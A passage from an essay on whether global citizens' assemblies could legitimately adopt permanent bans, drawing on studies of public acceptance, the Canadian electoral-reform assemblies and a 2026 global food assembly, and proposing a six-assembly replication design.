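Graham's results cover far more issues than the Irish experiment, so the rise in acceptance in the Irish experiment may have been partly due to the welfare scheme or to conditions in Ireland. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of their Citizens' Assembly before the experiment, and it had helped to settle arguments they cared about, whereas a global assembly would start without that record.

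### People like me

Outsiders may trust an assembly because they recognize themselves in its members. In March 2019, 49 people in Northern Ireland spent a day discussing whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. A few months later, researchers described the event to 1,018 people who had not attended. On a scale from 0 to 10 for similarity to themselves, respondents gave the participants an average of 6.1 and politicians 2.5. Each extra point of similarity to the participants went with about 0.6 points more willingness to accept the outcome, even after controlling for respondents' own opinions on the union.

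This was a survey, so we can't be sure that feeling similar to the members caused people to accept the result. People who already like citizens' assemblies may be more likely to see the members as similar to themselves. But respondents also thought it was important to include the other side. Unionists rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated including unionists at 7.9.

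A further Irish experiment, with 1,308 people in late 2022, tested what happens when an assembly resembles the population less closely. All the respondents were again on the losing side of the decision. They thought the process was much fairer if they read that an assembly closely mirroring the population had backed the decision than if parliament had acted alone. This gain in perceived fairness fell by about half when the assembly over-represented the other side by 5 percentage points, and disappeared at 20 points. Over-representing university graduates by 5 points also roughly halved it.

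The 2021 global assembly over-represented people who had stayed in education until 20 or later by about five percentage points. Hardly anyone outside the assembly knew this, but if its members had permanently banned something, opponents would have publicized the imbalance widely.

People seem to care about an assembly's membership mainly when somebody points out a flaw in it. In a Finnish experiment with 2,992 people, reading a climate jury's recommendations and the reasons for them increased trust in the jury. Information about its organizers, its members and their competence had no effect on general trust. Similarly, Graham found no noticeable difference between emphasizing an assembly's representativeness and emphasizing its deliberation.

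It is hard to say whom people would regard as similar to themselves in a global assembly. A dairy farmer in Kenya might feel closer to a dairy farmer in Peru than to a banker in Nairobi, in which case nationality would matter less than organizers tend to assume. Or she might see the assembly as 104 foreigners and one Kenyan she has never met. We can't tell from surveys about regional and national assemblies.

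### A village vote and a stronger UN

Most of these studies come from Western Europe, but a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, which the economist Benjamin Olken published in 2010, is also relevant. Some villages chose local development projects at meetings of representatives and others by direct vote. The two methods mostly led to similar projects, yet villagers were far more satisfied after voting directly. The decisions involved real money, and the result fits the Irish finding that people accept a result more readily when everyone could vote. The effect might be weaker in a world referendum, where each person would have a much smaller part.

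Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera (2022) surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about possible designs for the United Nations. They found wide support for maintaining or increasing its authority over member states, and for giving citizens more direct representation in it. But people who favor a stronger UN in general could still refuse to obey a permanent ban that a hundred strangers adopted.

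### Two assemblies, one question

The best natural comparison of two assemblies on one question comes from Canada. The citizens' assemblies of British Columbia and Ontario used much the same method to consider whether to replace the same voting system, and both narrowed the alternatives to the single transferable vote and a mixed proportional system. British Columbia's members chose the single transferable vote by 123 to 31 in 2004, but Ontario's chose the mixed system by 75 to 25 in 2007.

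Both assemblies agreed to replace the old system with a more proportional one, which is an impressive level of agreement. But they disagreed by wide margins about which system to adopt. Chance in the draw could not plausibly produce such a gap. The provinces differ in geography and politics, and the assemblies had different staff and teachers, so we can't tell which of these differences caused it. If either assembly had made its choice permanent, it would have entrenched a detail that a similar body rejected by three or four to one.

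Assemblies may therefore agree on a direction more reliably than on the wording of a rule, but a permanent commitment needs the wording. For example, every repeat of an assembly might endorse "be careful with gene drives", while "no release without the consent of every affected country" might pass the first time and fail the next.

Other cases hold more of the process constant. In the late 1990s, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls of their own customers. The share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from an average of 52% to 84%. In 2008, six American panels with 74 members in all considered technologies for enhancing human abilities. Their separate reports raised many of the same concerns, such as safety and unequal access. The Texas polls all used one method, and the six panels read the same background material and talked to each other online.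 Agreement under those conditions shows that the results did not depend much on which people took part, but not that a different organizer would get the same results.

Repeating an assembly's design with a different question reveals even less about whether its result would be repeated. Knobloch and Gastil, in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, combined data from 15 panels of the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot measure and reports to the rest. Comparing the panels can show whether members usually feel they have learned something, but not whether two panels given the same measure would reach the same verdict, because the panels studied different measures.

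The two global assemblies can't be compared directly either, since one discussed the climate and ecological crisis as a whole and the other discussed food. The Global Citizens' Assembly has compared the 22 calls of 2026 with an analysis of more than 7,000 other participatory processes. Mehr Demokratie lists four recurring directions for action, including putting farming communities at the centre of change and recognizing food as culture, which few people would vote against. None of the four refers to phasing down industrial animal farming, the call on which a second opinion would be most useful.

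### Twenty-nine points

Support for that call moved by 29 percentage points during the 2026 assembly, equivalent to about 30 of the 105 members changing sides. The same people answered at the start and the end, so chance in who was selected can't explain the change.

The 29-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing where members started. Every call finished with at least 85% support. If the 29 points are the rise in support for the call as finally adopted, then between 56% and 71% of members must have favoured it when they arrived, and the assembly turned an existing majority into near-unanimity. If the earlier survey used a different question, members might have started out mostly opposed. That would be a much bigger change, and it would leave members much further from the public they came from.

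One explanation for the shift is that the members learned. Rich Wilson, in his account for Democracy Without Borders, calls industrial animal production the biggest driver of tropical deforestation. A member who wanted to save forests but had never connected their loss with cheap meat would have good reason to change her mind on hearing this. Wilson adds that people from livestock farming communities were among those who changed their minds. They had the most to lose, so it is harder to dismiss the shift as city dwellers supporting a change that would threaten only other people's livelihoods.

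The other reading is that the process led members to that conclusion. Wilson writes that "Nobody engineered that", and he may be right about everyone's intentions, but the order of the sessions could still have influenced members. The Global Citizens' Assembly had them use scenarios to imagine the future they wanted before they weighed the trade-offs. A cattle farmer who objected once they were discussing who would lose would have been arguing against a future the group had already agreed on. The organizers also gave land use and consumption patterns as examples of areas for action, and discussing either leads quickly to livestock.

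Both readings are probably partly true, and the assembly's records could help tell them apart. If the members who learned the most facts also changed their views the most, that would be evidence for learning. If support rose by about the same amount in every small group, a forceful facilitator or member was probably not the cause, though the briefing they all received still could have been.

It would also help to know whether the change in members' views lasted after the assembly ended. If support rose from 60% to 89% and half of the gain wore off within a year, about 74% would still be in favour. But if it rose from 30% to 59%, the same loss would leave about 44%, which is no longer a majority.

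The effects of deliberation can last for a year. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend, America in One Room, and surveyed them again about a year later along with a control group that had stayed home. The two groups voted differently in the 2020 election, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lasting rise in political engagement. But a person can stay more engaged in politics and still return to her old opinion on a particular policy.

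### Asking the same question six times

A direct test would have several global assemblies answer the same question at the same time. Suppose the question is whether to adopt a worldwide ban on a technology, with the full text fixed in advance. Three teams of organizers, based in Nairobi, Delhi and São Paulo with separate staff and funders, each run two assemblies of 300 people. One assembly uses a briefing written jointly by supporters and opponents of the ban, and the other uses a briefing prepared by the team. Nobody publishes results until all six assemblies have voted.

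Each team also recruits a comparison group in the same way, but its members only answer the surveys and never meet. If their opinions shift too, the cause is probably the news. The table gives four possible voting patterns, with the percentage in favour under the shared briefing first and under the team's own briefing second.

| Nairobi | Delhi | São Paulo | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
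| 76, 74 | 78, 75 | 73, 77 | Informed people favour the ban whoever runs the assembly |
| 91, 89 | 74, 76 | 58, 61 | The result depends on the organizers |
| 62, 91 | 64, 48 | 61, 79 | The result depends on the briefing |
| 52, 49 | 50, 53 | 51, 48 | Informed people are evenly divided |

Results would vary somewhat by chance. If 75% of humanity would favour the ban after deliberating, support in the highest and lowest of six perfectly random assemblies of 300 people would differ by more than about 10 percentage points only one time in 20. If members of the same small group influence each other moderately, that threshold is closer to 14 points. A larger gap would suggest a cause other than chance.

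Only the first pattern would support a lasting commitment, and the organizers should judge it by the lowest result, since an average could hide an assembly that voted no. They should also check whether any region, or the people most affected, voted against the ban in all six. The same minority could be outvoted every time, even with a steady 75% in favour, and the repeated results would then be as strong evidence of its objection as of the majority's support.

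The members' reasons would also matter. If one assembly wants the ban because the technology is dangerous and another because the technology is against nature, new safety evidence could split them. The organizers should survey everyone again after one year and after five. If support stays above two-thirds, it is less likely to have been a product of the meetings.

Six assemblies held in 2030 would still share the blind spots of their time. A second round of six in 2040, with new members and ten more years of evidence, would be a harder test and probably a more important one. A renewable ban could apply between the two rounds.

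The same project could study acceptance by showing the results to people in many countries who had not taken part. Some would see only the vote, while others would also see the reasons and the minority's objections. Researchers should ask opponents of the ban whether they would comply with it and, separately, whether the assemblies had any right to impose it, since someone might well comply while denying that right.
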